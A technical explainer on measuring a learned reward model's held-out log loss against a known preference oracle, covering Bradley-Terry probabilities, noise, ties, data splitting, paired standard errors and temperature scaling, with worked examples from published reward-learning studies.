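# Comparing a reward model's held-out log loss with that of the preference oracle: how to measure the gap and what it says about ordering

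## Reward models, preference oracles and the loss that compares them

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's path, a few seconds of a video game or a chatbot's answer. Engineers use this number to train a second system, the policy, to produce behaviour that scores highly. People build reward models for tasks where nobody can write the scoring rule by hand, usually from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two items. A learning algorithm then fits the reward function to many such choices.

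A common test of a reward model measures how much probability it gives to the labellers' choices on pairs it was not trained on. The score, called the log loss, is hard to interpret on its own because labellers are inconsistent, so even a perfect reward model has a loss above zero. In a simulation, the experimenter wrote the process that generates the choices, and so can compute that process's log loss and subtract it from the reward model's. A difference of zero then means that the reward model predicts the choices as well as the process that generated them.

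### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for much later work. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games, and recorded which clip each person preferred. A network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's reward was the sum. A formula then turned the two sums into a probability that a person would pick the first clip.

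The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, starts from its original form, in which every item has a positive strength p and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = eʳ, divide top and bottom by the numerator, and the formula becomes

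P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function and rᵢ − rⱼ is the margin. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Multiplying every reward by ten pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but leaves the ranking unchanged. Many papers also multiply the margin by a factor β that describes how reliable the labeller is. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and at a very large β the item with the higher reward nearly always wins.

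Fitting the reward means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which is the principle of maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent of one another given the reward, the probability of the whole data set is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Each pair then contributes

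−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

to the total. Papers call the same quantity the negative log-likelihood or the cross-entropy loss, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) spells out that minimising cross-entropy and maximising likelihood are one operation.

A large network can memorise the choices it trains on, so its loss on those choices understates its loss on new ones. Researchers therefore set some pairs aside and compute the loss there. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each network in their ensemble, and tuned the training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. That ratio is a check on memorisation, but it doesn't measure how low the loss could have gone.

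### Log loss and its sign

The log loss of a reward model on n held-out pairs is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label on pair i and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to that label. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the cost of a single pair depends on the predicted margin and on which item the labeller picked:

| Predicted margin | Probability for the higher-scored item | Loss if the labeller picked it | Loss if the labeller picked the other |
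|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

The baseline in the first row is a model that assigns a probability of one half to every comparison. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whatever the labels are. A trained model can do worse than that because, as the last column shows, a few confident mistakes outweigh many confident successes.

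The sign varies from paper to paper. Lambert writes a loss, as do Christiano and colleagues, so lower is better. Work on robots more often reports the log-likelihood, which is the loss without its minus sign, so higher is better, the maximum is zero and a coin flip scores −0.693. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, report final scores from −0.220 down to −0.823. If these are means per pair in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the log losses are 0.220 and 0.823, and the second is worse than a coin flip. Dropping the minus sign gives a comparable log loss only when the score is a mean. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, define their log-likelihood measure as a sum over a set of comparisons, which grows in magnitude with the size of the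 set.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues use "log loss" to measure how much belief a learner places on the true reward weights, not how well it predicts held-out pairs. The learner chooses which of several human teachers to consult, some more error-prone than others, and keeps a probability distribution Q over the weights of the reward function. Its log loss is −log Q(w_true), and computing it requires the true weights but no test set. Over continuous weights Q is a density, which can exceed one, so this log loss can be negative and the 0.693 mark does not apply to it. Barnett and colleagues abbreviate log loss as LL, which Ellis and colleagues use for log-likelihood, where higher is better.

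### Oracle, floor and gap

Writers on reward learning often use "oracle" for whoever answers the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the word to the human labeller and treats the Bradley-Terry formula as the model that generates the labeller's answers. For measuring a gap the word needs a narrower sense: an oracle is a labelling process whose probabilities the experimenter knows. Usually it consists of a true reward r* and a rule that turns margins into choice probabilities. With the logistic rule,

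oracle: p*(A over B) = σ(r*(A) − r*(B)).

With human labellers, r* is something researchers assume and cannot observe. In a simulation they have written it themselves.

The floor is the log loss of the oracle on the same held-out labels that test the learned reward:

floor: L* = −(1/n) Σ ln p*(yᵢ).

Over many labels it settles at the average entropy of the oracle's choices, meaning the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows every probability. The gap is what the learned reward loses on top of that:

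gap: G = L − L*.

Anyone working with log-likelihoods gets the same number by subtracting the model's mean log-likelihood from the oracle's.

Suppose the oracle picks the better item of every pair 80% of the time. The floor, which is the lowest expected log loss any model can reach, is then 0.500 nats. A learned reward that gives the better item a probability of 0.7 on every pair has an expected log loss of 0.526, so its gap is 0.026. A coin flip has a log loss of 0.693, so the model has made 87% of the possible improvement over a coin flip, although its loss is only about a quarter of the way from 0.693 to zero. If the oracle always picked the better item, the floor would be zero, and the same log loss of 0.526 would be a gap of 0.526, indicating a weak model rather than a nearly finished one.

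The expected gap cannot be negative, because it equals a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The gap measured on a small test set can still be negative by chance.

### Right probabilities and right ordering

The gap directly reflects how accurate the predicted probabilities are on pairs like those in the test set. Most people who train a reward model care more about the ordering, meaning which item of each pair has the higher reward, regardless of by how much. They want the learned reward to give the better item the higher reward wherever it will be used.

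A reward model can order every pair correctly and still have a high log loss because its rewards are on the wrong scale. For example, a learned reward that ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 5 gives probability 0.993 to choices that the 80% oracle makes only 80% of the time. Its log loss is about 1.007, well above that of a coin flip. Dividing all its rewards by 3.6 lowers the loss to about the oracle's own, without reordering any pairs. Engineers routinely rescale learned rewards. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) regularly normalised the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen to keep the later reinforcement learning stable. This preserves the ordering of equal-length clips, but a log loss computed from the rescaled rewards measures a different model from the one that training produced.

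Ellis and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of ways two reward functions could agree. Under log-likelihood, two reward functions agree if they assign the same probabilities to the possible answers to comparisons. Under another of their measures, they agree if they rank a set of trajectories (recorded runs of behaviour) alike. This ranking measure is stricter than plain ordering because it also depends on how much better one trajectory is than another.

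They also address the "wherever" in the second question, writing that the test comparisons should represent the environment where the learned reward will be used. If people compare trajectories in a simulator but the reward will steer a real robot, the test set should contain real-robot trajectories. Log loss is an average over the sampled pairs, so a feature of the reward that matters for only a few trajectories barely changes it, and a feature that matters for none of the sampled trajectories doesn't change it at all. A reward can therefore score well and still be wrong on trajectories outside the test set.

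### Why researchers report held-out likelihood

Held-out log-likelihood is best suited to active reward learning, where an algorithm chooses each comparison to learn as much as possible from few answers. Researchers there need a score they can recompute after every few answers, and the alternatives are awkward.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one can compare the learned weights with the true ones. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment as the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It also defines relative reward, which is the true reward of the path that is best under the learned weights, divided by the true reward of the truly best path. Both measures need the true weights, which a human user cannot supply. Alignment also stops making sense for neural networks, because two networks with quite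 different weights can compute the same function. One can instead train a policy on the learned reward and measure how well it performs, but Ellis and colleagues point out that a bad result may come from the policy training. Held-out likelihood needs only labels and a model that outputs probabilities.

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) explain that they study reward learning, not reward optimisation. They therefore report the log-likelihood of a held-out preference set alongside alignment, rather than the return of an optimised policy. They compared ways of choosing comparisons in batches of ten across five simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object and landing a spacecraft. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated users who never made a mistake. Log-likelihood and alignment suit their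 claim about how fast the reward estimate improves with each answer much better than they would suit a claim about the resulting behaviour.

Zhou and Biyik apply the same practice to neural networks. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks the uncertainty of a reward network in a small subspace of its parameters, and they compare it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method starts with eight comparisons and gets 60 more, and they rank the methods by log-likelihood on 3,000 test comparisons. PreferenceEKF matches or beats the best of the others. This ranking doesn't require the floor, because all the methods are scored on the same test labels and subtracting the same number from each score doesn't change the differences between them.

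The tables give no score for the oracle itself, so it is harder to tell how good the winner is in absolute terms. Zhou and Biyik drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model with β = 7, which made roughly 5 to 15% of them mistaken, depending on the task. Those rates put the floor, which is the oracle's own log loss, somewhere between 0.07 and 0.42 nats. It is lowest if the mistakes all fall on pairs where the oracle's preference is 50/50, and highest if every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. PreferenceEKF's best log loss in the table of final scores is 0.22, so the gap might be 0.15 or almost nothing. However, a passage in their appendix describes the labels of the main experiments differently, with the higher-return trajectory always winning. If that is right, the floor is zero and the gap is 0.22.

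## Choosing the oracle and how it labels pairs

The gap between the log loss of Zhou and Biyik's best model and that of the oracle could be 0.22 nats or almost zero, depending on how they produced their labels. Anyone who builds an oracle must decide where the true reward comes from, how a margin becomes a label, how much noise to add, how to handle ties, and which pairs to draw. All of these choices affect the floor, and under some of them no reward function can reach the floor, however well it orders the pairs.

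### The source of the true reward

A simulator that keeps score already provides a true reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used the scores of nine Atari games as the true reward in most of its experiments. The experimenters blacked out the score on the screen so that the network could not read it. They also replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong. The floor must be computed from the reward that includes this penalty, because the unmodified game score would order some pairs differently.

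*Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) takes the true reward from a column of an existing data set, such as the market price of a footballer or the credit score of a bank client. A made-up function also works, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) generates one at random for a simulation. Such rewards are exact and easy to obtain, but nobody has a formula or a column of true values for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

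For text, researchers therefore use a gold reward model, a large fixed model whose output they treat as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained learned rewards of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold model with 6 billion. All of these models use the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from applying in real settings. If a learned reward shared the gold model's blind spots, the gap would understate its error. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used different model families, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and learned rewards of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3.

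### Deterministic and sampled labels

A deterministic oracle always picks the item with the higher reward, so the floor on expected log loss is zero. A sampling oracle draws each label at random using the probability from the logistic formula, so the worse item sometimes wins and the floor is positive.

With deterministic labels, a reward model can lower its log loss just by scaling up its rewards. Suppose it orders every pair correctly, always with a margin of 2. Its log loss is 0.127. Doubling all its rewards cuts this to 0.018 without changing the order of any pair, and the loss approaches zero only as the margins go to infinity. A gap of 0.127 could therefore come from this perfect ranking with margins of 2, or from a reward model with margins of 4 that misorders 2.7% of the pairs.

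With sampled labels, expected log loss is lowest when the learned reward's margins match the oracle's. If the oracle's margin is 2 on every pair, the better item wins 88% of the time and the lowest possible expected log loss is 0.365 nats. A learned reward with margins of 2 reaches that minimum. Doubling its margins raises the expected log loss to 0.495 nats, because the loss is 4.018 nats on each of the 12% of labels that favour the worse item.

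Deterministic labels also carry less information about the size of a reward difference. In the Atari experiments, a pair of clips worth 10 and 11 points got the same label as a pair worth 10 and 100. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* points out that a model can learn that these gaps differ in size only if the training data happens to include pairs that link the clips through intermediate rewards. Sampled labels give direct evidence of the size, because the better clip wins more often when the difference is larger.

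Gao and colleagues chose deterministic labels after sampling them gave noisier results. Their gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They reserved 10% of these comparisons for computing the validation loss, which has a floor of zero because the labels are deterministic. They later compared this loss with the gold reward reached after optimisation.

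Hard labels of this kind leave the learned rewards miscalibrated, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because a label of 1 is the same whether the gold model was nearly indifferent or nearly certain. They corrected for this after the experiments by rescaling each learned model's outputs to minimise the cross-entropy on a second set of labels, which were soft. Each soft label was the gold model's probability for the first answer, such as 0.73, instead of a 0 or a 1. The rescaling doesn't change which of n answers scores highest, so best-of-n selection still picks the same one. Soft labels have the same floor as sampled labels in expectation, but without the sampling noise.

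Aouad and colleagues compared both kinds of label on the same pairs. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. The 70B gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs once deterministically and once by sampling from the Bradley-Terry formula. For each size of learned reward, they kept the starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the evaluation responses the same, so only the label noise differed.

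Of the sampled labels, 33.6% disagreed with their deterministic counterparts. At that rate, the lowest expected log loss a model can reach on sampled labels is between 0.47 and 0.64 nats, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs. The gap between a coin flip and a perfect model is therefore between 0.05 and 0.23 nats, compared with 0.693 nats on the deterministic labels.

### How much noise, and of what kind

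The noise in a sampling oracle depends on the size of the margins, and so on the units of the true reward. Fayazbakhsh and colleagues describe two ways of turning known values into probabilities. The first uses the values as Bradley-Terry strengths, so a footballer worth 20 million beats one worth 10 million with probability 20/(20 + 10), or two thirds, in any currency. The second applies the logistic function to the difference between the values. If prices are in millions, the margin is 10 and the more expensive player almost always wins, but if they are in tens of millions, the margin is 1 and he wins 73% of the time. The first method is equivalent to applying the logistic function to the difference in log prices, so a reward learned from its labels should be compared with log price.

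Gold scores have the same problem. Gao and colleagues normalised theirs to a variance of one, and this rescaling changes the probabilities that the logistic formula produces from the scores. Aouad and colleagues divide the margin by β in the theoretical part of their paper, so a larger β means a noisier labeller, the reverse of the usual convention.

Another kind of noise flips labels at random, regardless of the margin. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tested its method with 10%, 20% and 40% of the non-neutral labels flipped. If the oracle is otherwise deterministic, those rates give log-loss floors of 0.325, 0.500 and 0.673 nats. At 40%, a perfect model's loss is only 0.02 nats lower than that of a model that always predicts 50%.

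Random flips also leave a gap in log loss that remains even with unlimited data and a perfect ordering. At a flip rate of 10%, the better item wins 90% of the time in every pair, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. If the learned reward puts A 2.2 above B and B 2.2 above C, then A is 4.4 above C, and the logistic formula predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. The true figure is still 90%, so no reward function can match all three probabilities.

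The remedy is to build the flips into the formula that scores the learned reward. If a fraction ε of labels flip, the predicted probability becomes

p = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(margin).

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used this form with ε = 0.05, on the assumption that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. The loss on any single label is then at most 3.0 nats, and even a correct prediction made with complete confidence has a loss of 0.051 nats.

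*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, combines several imperfections in one simulated teacher. The teacher skips a pair if neither clip earns enough reward, calls the clips equal if their rewards are close, and otherwise samples from the logistic formula. It can also give more weight to the most recent moments of a clip. A reward model that simply adds up the rewards from each moment cannot reproduce that weighting, so more data will not remove that part of its gap. According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the teacher also flips some answers at random, and two of the methods tested did well only when the teacher made no errors.

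Noise makes an oracle more like a person in only one respect. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists two other differences: people give less direct feedback than exact values, and they label much less of the data. A moderate noise level is the most useful for measuring a gap, because the scale of the reward is nearly unconstrained when there is almost no noise, and good and bad models have almost the same loss when there is a lot.

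### Ties

In some pairs, neither item is better. In the Atari experiments, the label for such a tie was one half for each clip. The loss on a tied pair is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which has a minimum of 0.693 at p = ½. If all other labels are deterministic, the floor is the share of ties multiplied by 0.693, so a data set with 60% ties has a floor of 0.416. Breaking ties with a coin flip gives the same floor in expectation. Aouad and colleagues did this for exact ties, so even their noiseless labels have a floor slightly above zero if any ties occurred.

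The share of ties varied a lot between the Atari games. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so many pairs were two clips with no points. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* plotted the training loss in each game against the floor set by the ties. The loss came close to the floor in four games, was 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and was more than four times the floor in Enduro.

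The agent learned to play Enduro well, even though Enduro looks like the reward model's worst failure. The racing game awards points continuously according to speed, so nearly identical clips often differed by a single point and the oracle did not label them as ties. The reward model learned large differences, such as crashes, but not these small ones. A tie threshold like the one in *B-Pref* would have labelled many of these pairs as ties. The ratio of loss to floor also exaggerates the problem. A loss four times a floor of 0.02 exceeds it by 0.06, whereas a loss 50% above a floor of 0.4 exceeds it by 0.2. If the plotted loss includes the allowance for random answers, a further 0.051 nats on every untied pair was unavoidable.

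Many data sets contain no ties because the labellers had to choose or because someone removed the tied pairs. These two policies distort the margins in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues work with an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967, in which

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B)),

and the probability left over goes to a tie. At θ = 1 ties never happen, and larger values make them more common. Liu and colleagues prove that if labellers choose at random whenever they see a tie, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model underestimates the strength of preference. They don't treat the removal of ties, but their formula implies that it has the opposite effect. Among the remaining labels the odds in favour of A are P(A over B)/P(B over A), and for a true margin Δ the logarithm of those odds is

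Δ + ln[(1 + θe^Δ) / (θ + e^Δ)].

The added term is positive whenever Δ is, and it can grow as large as ln θ. For a true margin of 1, the margins implied by the labels are:

| θ | Share of labels that are ties | Margin if ties become random choices | Margin if ties are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.58 | 1.64 |

The distorted margins still have the right sign, but as with random flips, they don't add up along a chain of items, so one reward function can only approximate them. Dropping ties also lowers the floor because it removes the most uncertain pairs. The floor will then be wrong unless the oracle's probabilities are recomputed for the remaining labels.

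How much this matters depends on how common ties are, which depends on the labeler. Liu and colleagues used two language models to look for ties in a data set of more than 160,000 human comparisons. One found 847, about 0.5%, and the other found 3,553, about 2%.

### Which pairs to draw and how to split them

An oracle's floor depends on the pairs it labels. Under the logistic rule, the floor is 0.090 for pairs with a margin of 4 and 0.663 for pairs with a margin of 0.5. Two answers to one prompt from the same chatbot are likely to be close in quality, so the floor is higher for such pairs than for pairs drawn from a mixture of good and terrible answers.

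The oracle should also label every test pair. Some of the Atari runs added pairs made from a human demonstration and an early clip of the agent, then trained only on demonstrations, and marked the demonstration as better without consulting the game score. A test set with such pairs would mix two labelling rules, and the game-score oracle's floor would not apply to it. In active learning, where the algorithm picks its own training pairs, the test pairs need to be drawn separately. For each data set, Fayazbakhsh and colleagues tested all their methods on the same 20,000 randomly sampled pairs.

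Holding out random pairs is not enough if the same items also appear in training pairs. A model trained on pairs where A beat B and B beat C can predict that A beats C from each item's record of wins and losses, as in a chess rating system, without learning what makes an item good.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to measure this effect. It trained a model to predict which of two machine-learning programs would score better when run. The model reads both programs together instead of giving each a reward, but it can memorise programs just as a reward model can. Its accuracy was 79.4% on all 12,438 test pairs and 71.5% on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new. Before training, the same model also did worse on the 501 pairs (48.1%, compared with 54.5% on all pairs), so most of the drop was not memorisation. Training raised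 accuracy by 24.9 percentage points on all pairs and by 23.4 on the 501. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so the test does not show how the model would do on a new task.

For chatbots, the prompt corresponds to the task, and Aouad and colleagues evaluated on 128 prompts that were absent from training. They also used each response in only one pair. This keeps training responses out of the test set, but a random split of the pairs would still put the same prompts on both sides. Two video clips cut from one recording may overlap, so each recording should go entirely to one side. Any constant used to rescale the rewards also needs its own data. Lee and colleagues fitted theirs on 250 pairs that they used for neither training nor the final test.

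Splitting an existing set of comparisons by item wastes many of them. If 80% of the items go to training and 20% to testing, about 64% of randomly formed pairs fall entirely in the training set and 4% in the test set. The remaining 32% contain one item from each set and must be discarded. A simulated oracle avoids this waste because the experimenter can split the items first, form pairs within each group, and have the oracle label as many as the test requires.

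## Computing the gap and its margin of error

The expected gap measures how far the learned reward's probabilities are from the oracle's, averaged over the sampled pairs. Take one pair, in which the oracle picks item A with probability p and the learned reward predicts A with probability q. If the label is A, the model's loss exceeds the oracle's by ln(p/q), and if the label is B, it exceeds the oracle's by ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The oracle generates the labels, so A comes up with probability p, and the average excess is

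KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the oracle's probability to the model's, and its average over all pairs is the expected gap. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove more generally that, for any finite set of labels, expected log loss is an expected KL divergence plus an entropy. Here the entropy is the floor, which doesn't depend on the model.

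The divergence cannot be negative because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to x = q/p and x = (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives

−KL(p‖q) ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0.

Equality requires q = p, so the expected gap is zero only if the model and the oracle give the same probability for almost every pair that the sampling process produces.

As an example, suppose a test set contains three equally common pairs. The probabilities below are for the item that the oracle favours.

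| Pair | Oracle | Model | Oracle's expected loss | Model's expected loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.3251 | 0.3360 | 0.0109 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.6109 | 0.6173 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.6881 | 0.6979 | 0.0098 |
| Average | | | 0.5414 | 0.5504 | 0.0090 |

For pair 1, the oracle's expected loss is −0.9 ln 0.90 − 0.1 ln 0.10 = 0.3251 and the model's is −0.9 ln 0.85 − 0.1 ln 0.15 = 0.3360. Averaged over all the pairs, the floor is 0.541 and the gap is 0.0090. The model orders pair 1 correctly and pair 3 incorrectly, but pair 1 adds more to the gap.

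### Three ways to estimate the gap

In practice the experimenter draws a sample of pairs, here 1,000, and the oracle labels each once. The crudest estimate of the gap subtracts two average losses measured on different samples, for example when the oracle's loss comes from an earlier batch of labels. The model's loss on a single label ranges from 0.16 to 1.90 with a standard deviation of 0.446, so its average has a standard error of 0.446/√1000 = 0.0141. The oracle's average loss has a standard error of 0.0149. Because the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(0.0141² + 0.0149²) = 0.0205, more than twice the gap.

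Replacing the sampled floor with its exact value, 0.541, removes only the oracle's share of the error. The remaining error, 0.0141, is still larger than the gap.

It is much better to subtract the two losses label by label and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for comparing two language models on the same questions. When the oracle's less likely choice comes up, it usually raises both losses, and the subtraction removes most of that shared noise. In the example, the model's loss minus the oracle's is:

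| Pair | Label is the favoured item | Label is the other item | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.057 (90% of labels) | −0.405 (10%) | 0.0194 |
| 2 | −0.069 (70%) | +0.182 (30%) | 0.0133 |
| 3 | +0.136 (55%) | −0.145 (45%) | 0.0196 |

The average of the last column is 0.0174. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.0090², leaves a variance of 0.0173 and a standard deviation of 0.132. The standard error is 0.132/√1000 = 0.0042, and a 95% interval centred on the true gap would run from 0.001 to 0.017. Pairing cuts the standard error by a factor of five here, so a floor computed on the same 1,000 labels gives a more accurate gap than the exact floor does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

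The standard error should come from the differences themselves. Miller also gives a formula for the benefit of pairing that uses the correlation between two models' average scores on each question and assumes that their random errors are unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for two chatbots that sample their answers separately, but here both losses depend on the same random label. In the example, the formula would give a standard error of 0.019 instead of 0.0042.

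If the oracle's probabilities are available, the experimenter can skip the labels, compute KL(p‖q) for each pair and average the results. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the same idea, known as Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average wherever that average can be computed. The paper proves that the resulting estimator has the same expected value and never has higher variance. It averages over every possible next token of a language model, whereas a comparison has only two outcomes.

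The remaining error comes only from which pairs were drawn. The three divergences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.0019, so the standard error for 1,000 pairs is 0.00006.

| Estimate | Standard error with 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses from different samples | 0.0205 | 422,000 in each sample |
| Model's loss minus the exact floor | 0.0141 | 199,000 |
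| Paired difference on the same labels | 0.0042 | 17,300 |
| Average KL | 0.00006 | 4 |

The last row looks more precise than it would in practice because the three divergences are so similar. Real reward models are nearly right on some pairs and badly wrong on others, so the average needs many more than four pairs. The average still has no label noise, and it requires no more information than the paired difference, since both use the oracle's probabilities.

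The paired difference can still be used to check that the labels came from the stated oracle. If they did, the difference should agree with the average KL to within its standard error, and the oracle's own loss should be close to its average entropy. If the labelling code had always picked the favoured item by mistake, the oracle's loss in the example would be 0.353 instead of 0.541, a discrepancy of more than 12 standard errors. Running this check on the labels from Zhou and Biyik's main experiments would show which of their two descriptions is right.

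### Negative gaps and unreliable standard errors

A gap estimated from labels can be negative, even though the average KL it estimates never is. When the less likely item of pair 1 wins, the oracle's loss is 2.303 and the model's is 1.897, because the oracle gave that outcome a probability of 10% and the model gave it 15%. If, by chance, the less likely item wins in more than 12.4% of pair 1's labels, the model has a lower average loss on that pair than the oracle. Over all three pairs, the paired estimate is negative about 1.5% of the time with 1,000 labels and about a quarter of the time with 100.

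A negative estimate suggests that the sample is too small to distinguish the gap from zero. Rounding it up to zero would bias an average over repeated experiments. Amini and colleagues discuss a popular correction that adds q/p − 1 to each log ratio ln(p/q), where p and q are now the probabilities of the observed label. The added term averages zero, and the corrected terms are never negative. In the example, the correction lowers the standard error to 0.0005. Amini and colleagues warn that it can also make the variance much larger. With two outcomes, the exact KL is just as easy to compute.

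The standard error can mislead if the oracle is nearly certain. Suppose every pair has an oracle probability of 0.999 and a model probability of 0.99, so the true gap is 0.0067. In a test set of 200 labels, there is an 82% chance that the favoured item always wins, which gives an estimate of 0.0090 with a standard error of zero. This estimate is too high because the sample contains no label for the other item, which would have a loss difference of about −2.3 nats.

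### How many labels a small gap needs

For paired differences, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap².

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In the example, the number of labels needed is 7.85 × 0.0173 / 0.0090², or about 1,700. With only 1,000, the chance of detection is 58%.

For a gap of 0.001, the same variance would give 136,000 labels. That is far too many, because the variance shrinks along with the gap. A covariance formula in Amini and colleagues implies that when the model is close to the oracle, the variance of a single difference is about twice the gap. The example already comes close, with a variance of 0.0173 and twice the gap equal to 0.0181. For a gap of 0.001 the variance is therefore about 0.002, and

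n = 7.85 × 0.002 / 0.001² ≈ 15,700.

Since the true gap cannot be negative, a one-sided test is reasonable and needs about 12,400 labels. Measuring the two losses on separate samples and subtracting one from the other would take about 3.5 million labels in each sample.

The figure of 136,000 applies to the harder task of distinguishing two reward models whose losses differ by 0.001 but whose predictions differ as much as the model's and the oracle's do in the example. Researchers who compare training methods often face this task.

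If the oracle's probabilities are known, detecting a gap doesn't require a statistical test. The KL divergence is positive on any pair where the model's probability differs from the oracle's, so the gap is positive if such pairs occur with non-zero probability. More pairs only help estimate the gap's size.

### Separating the scale of the margins from the rest

We can measure how much of the gap comes from margins that are all too large or all too small by multiplying every margin by a positive number b, which makes the predicted probability σ(b × margin). We choose the b that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of pairs. The part of the gap due to scale is then the gap on the test pairs without b minus the gap with b.

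This method, called temperature scaling, is standard for classifiers, where the temperature is 1/b. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) estimate calibration error as the loss before recalibration minus the loss after it. They note that the log loss is convex in b, so a program can find the best value by bisection on the slope of the loss. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) call the same difference calibration loss. They recommend that developers use it only for diagnosis and judge a model's probabilities by its total loss.

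In the three-pair example, the best b is 1.04, which lowers the gap from 0.0090 to 0.0088. Scale accounts for only 0.0002 of the gap because the model's margin is too small on pair 1 and too large on pair 2, and no common factor corrects both. Doubling all of the model's rewards raises the gap to 0.074 and lowers the best b to 0.52. The gap left after rescaling is still 0.0088, so scale now accounts for almost all of the gap.

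Before training, Lee and colleagues' model for comparing programs had a log loss of 1.525, more than twice that of a coin flip. Dividing its log-odds by 12.29 lowered the loss to 0.685 and left its accuracy at 54.5%. The model had been very overconfident, and even with this corrected, it was barely better than guessing. After training, rescaling lowered its loss only from 0.4364 to 0.4332. The part of the gap due to scale doesn't depend on the floor, so it can be measured even when the process that produced the labels is unknown.

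Fitting b on the test pairs would make the remainder look too small. Berta and colleagues and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) both point out that a single parameter rarely overfits much, but the gaps here are so small that even slight overfitting matters. In the example, a b fitted on 1,000 sampled labels has a standard error of about 0.07. That error adds about 0.0005 to the expected loss on new pairs, more than the 0.0002 that the ideal b saves. Fitting b to the oracle's probabilities avoids the label noise, and Gao and colleagues did this when they rescaled their reward models on soft labels. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* points out, no best b exists if the model makes no errors on the data used for the fit, which can easily happen with deterministic labels.

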